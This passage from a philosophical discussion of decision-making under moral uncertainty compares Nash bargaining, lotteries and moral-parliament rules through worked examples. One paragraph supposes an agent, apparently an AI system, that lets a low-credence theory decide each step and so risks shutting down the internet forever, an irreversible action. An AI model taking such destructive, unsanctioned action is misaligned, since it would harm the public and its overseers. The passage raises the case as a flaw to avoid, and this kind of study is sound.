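Defenders of bargaining can reply that stakes matter once the representatives bargain over several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to help homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. She has equal credence in two theories. Total utilitarianism slightly favors killing the one and strongly favors reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favors helping the homeless and strongly opposes the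 killing. Under the Nash rule, Jenny tosses a coin for each decision if she treats them separately. If she treats them together, each representative concedes the decision that matters less to its theory, so she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk.

So the verdict depends on what counts as a single decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent's options are all the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should. But nobody can decide on a plan for the rest of their life, so the representatives do not have to negotiate about everything.

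The reply explains how a theory's influence can vary between decisions, but not why a theory with high stakes in every decision should have more influence overall. An agent who splits her credence equally between Singer's demanding ethics and Dudeism may still spend half her resources on taking it easy. Kaczmarek and colleagues welcome this freedom. In their example, George has some sympathy for Singer's view but mostly believes that giving to charity is optional. He may give away only the share of his money that matches his credence in Singer's view and spend the rest on a car. People who hedge because they fear doing something gravely wrong will probably find this too lenient.

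### Lotteries and consistency over time

The Nash product depends on the expected value under each hypothesis, calculated before any lottery takes place. The steward's 40/35/25 split therefore scores the same as a lottery with a 40% chance of putting all 100 units into kind 1, a 35% chance of putting them into kind 2 and a 25% chance of putting them into kind 3. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with such a lottery. If they are right, the rule leads to splitting but doesn't capture why people want to split.

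It also violates the independence axiom. If the steward has equal credence in H1 and H2 and must give everything to kind 1 or kind 2, either choice gives one hypothesis nothing, so both choices have a product of zero. Independence therefore implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than either choice, but the toss gives each hypothesis an expected 50 points and so has a product of 50.

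The violation can make the steward inconsistent. If the coin selects kind 1, going ahead with it still has a product of zero, while another toss has a product of 50. A steward who reconsiders will want to toss again, and would give up units to do so. The natural reply is that the steward should honor the first toss as part of a binding contract. This works, but the steward must then justify giving H2 nothing by appealing to a chance that H2 has already lost.

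Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat the violation as an objection in itself, because Harsanyi's theorem suggests that any rule that really differs from the expected-value rule must break one of the axioms behind it. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the expected-value rule. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that in the version published in 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

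An agent that won't use lotteries faces a different problem. Suppose three options are worth 10, 1 and 0 under a moderate theory with 99.999% credence, and 0, 1 and 10 under a theory with the remaining 0.001%. If the disagreement point is zero for both theories, the first and third options each have a product of zero, so the agent must take the second. The improbable theory is enough to rule out an option that is ten times as good under the theory the agent almost fully believes. If lotteries are allowed, the agent can take the first option with probability 99.999% and the third otherwise, for a product of almost 10.

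Small chances add up when an agent acts repeatedly. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory with 0.1% credence that favors a disastrous action, such as shutting down the internet forever. An agent that let a randomly chosen theory decide at every step would have about a 63% chance of taking the action within 1,000 steps. Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids this problem because the agent always takes the option with the most votes.

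Following the majority brings back the problem of Gustafsson's three offers. For each offer, theories with two-thirds of the credence favor accepting it, but accepting all three is worse under every theory. A parliament that considered the offers together would not accept all three. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament that decides each question separately can choose a series of actions that every theory regards as worse than another available series, while one that settles a lifetime of choices at once is impossible to use. Deciding all foreseeable choices together reduces the problem, but it doesn't help if the second and third offers are unexpected.
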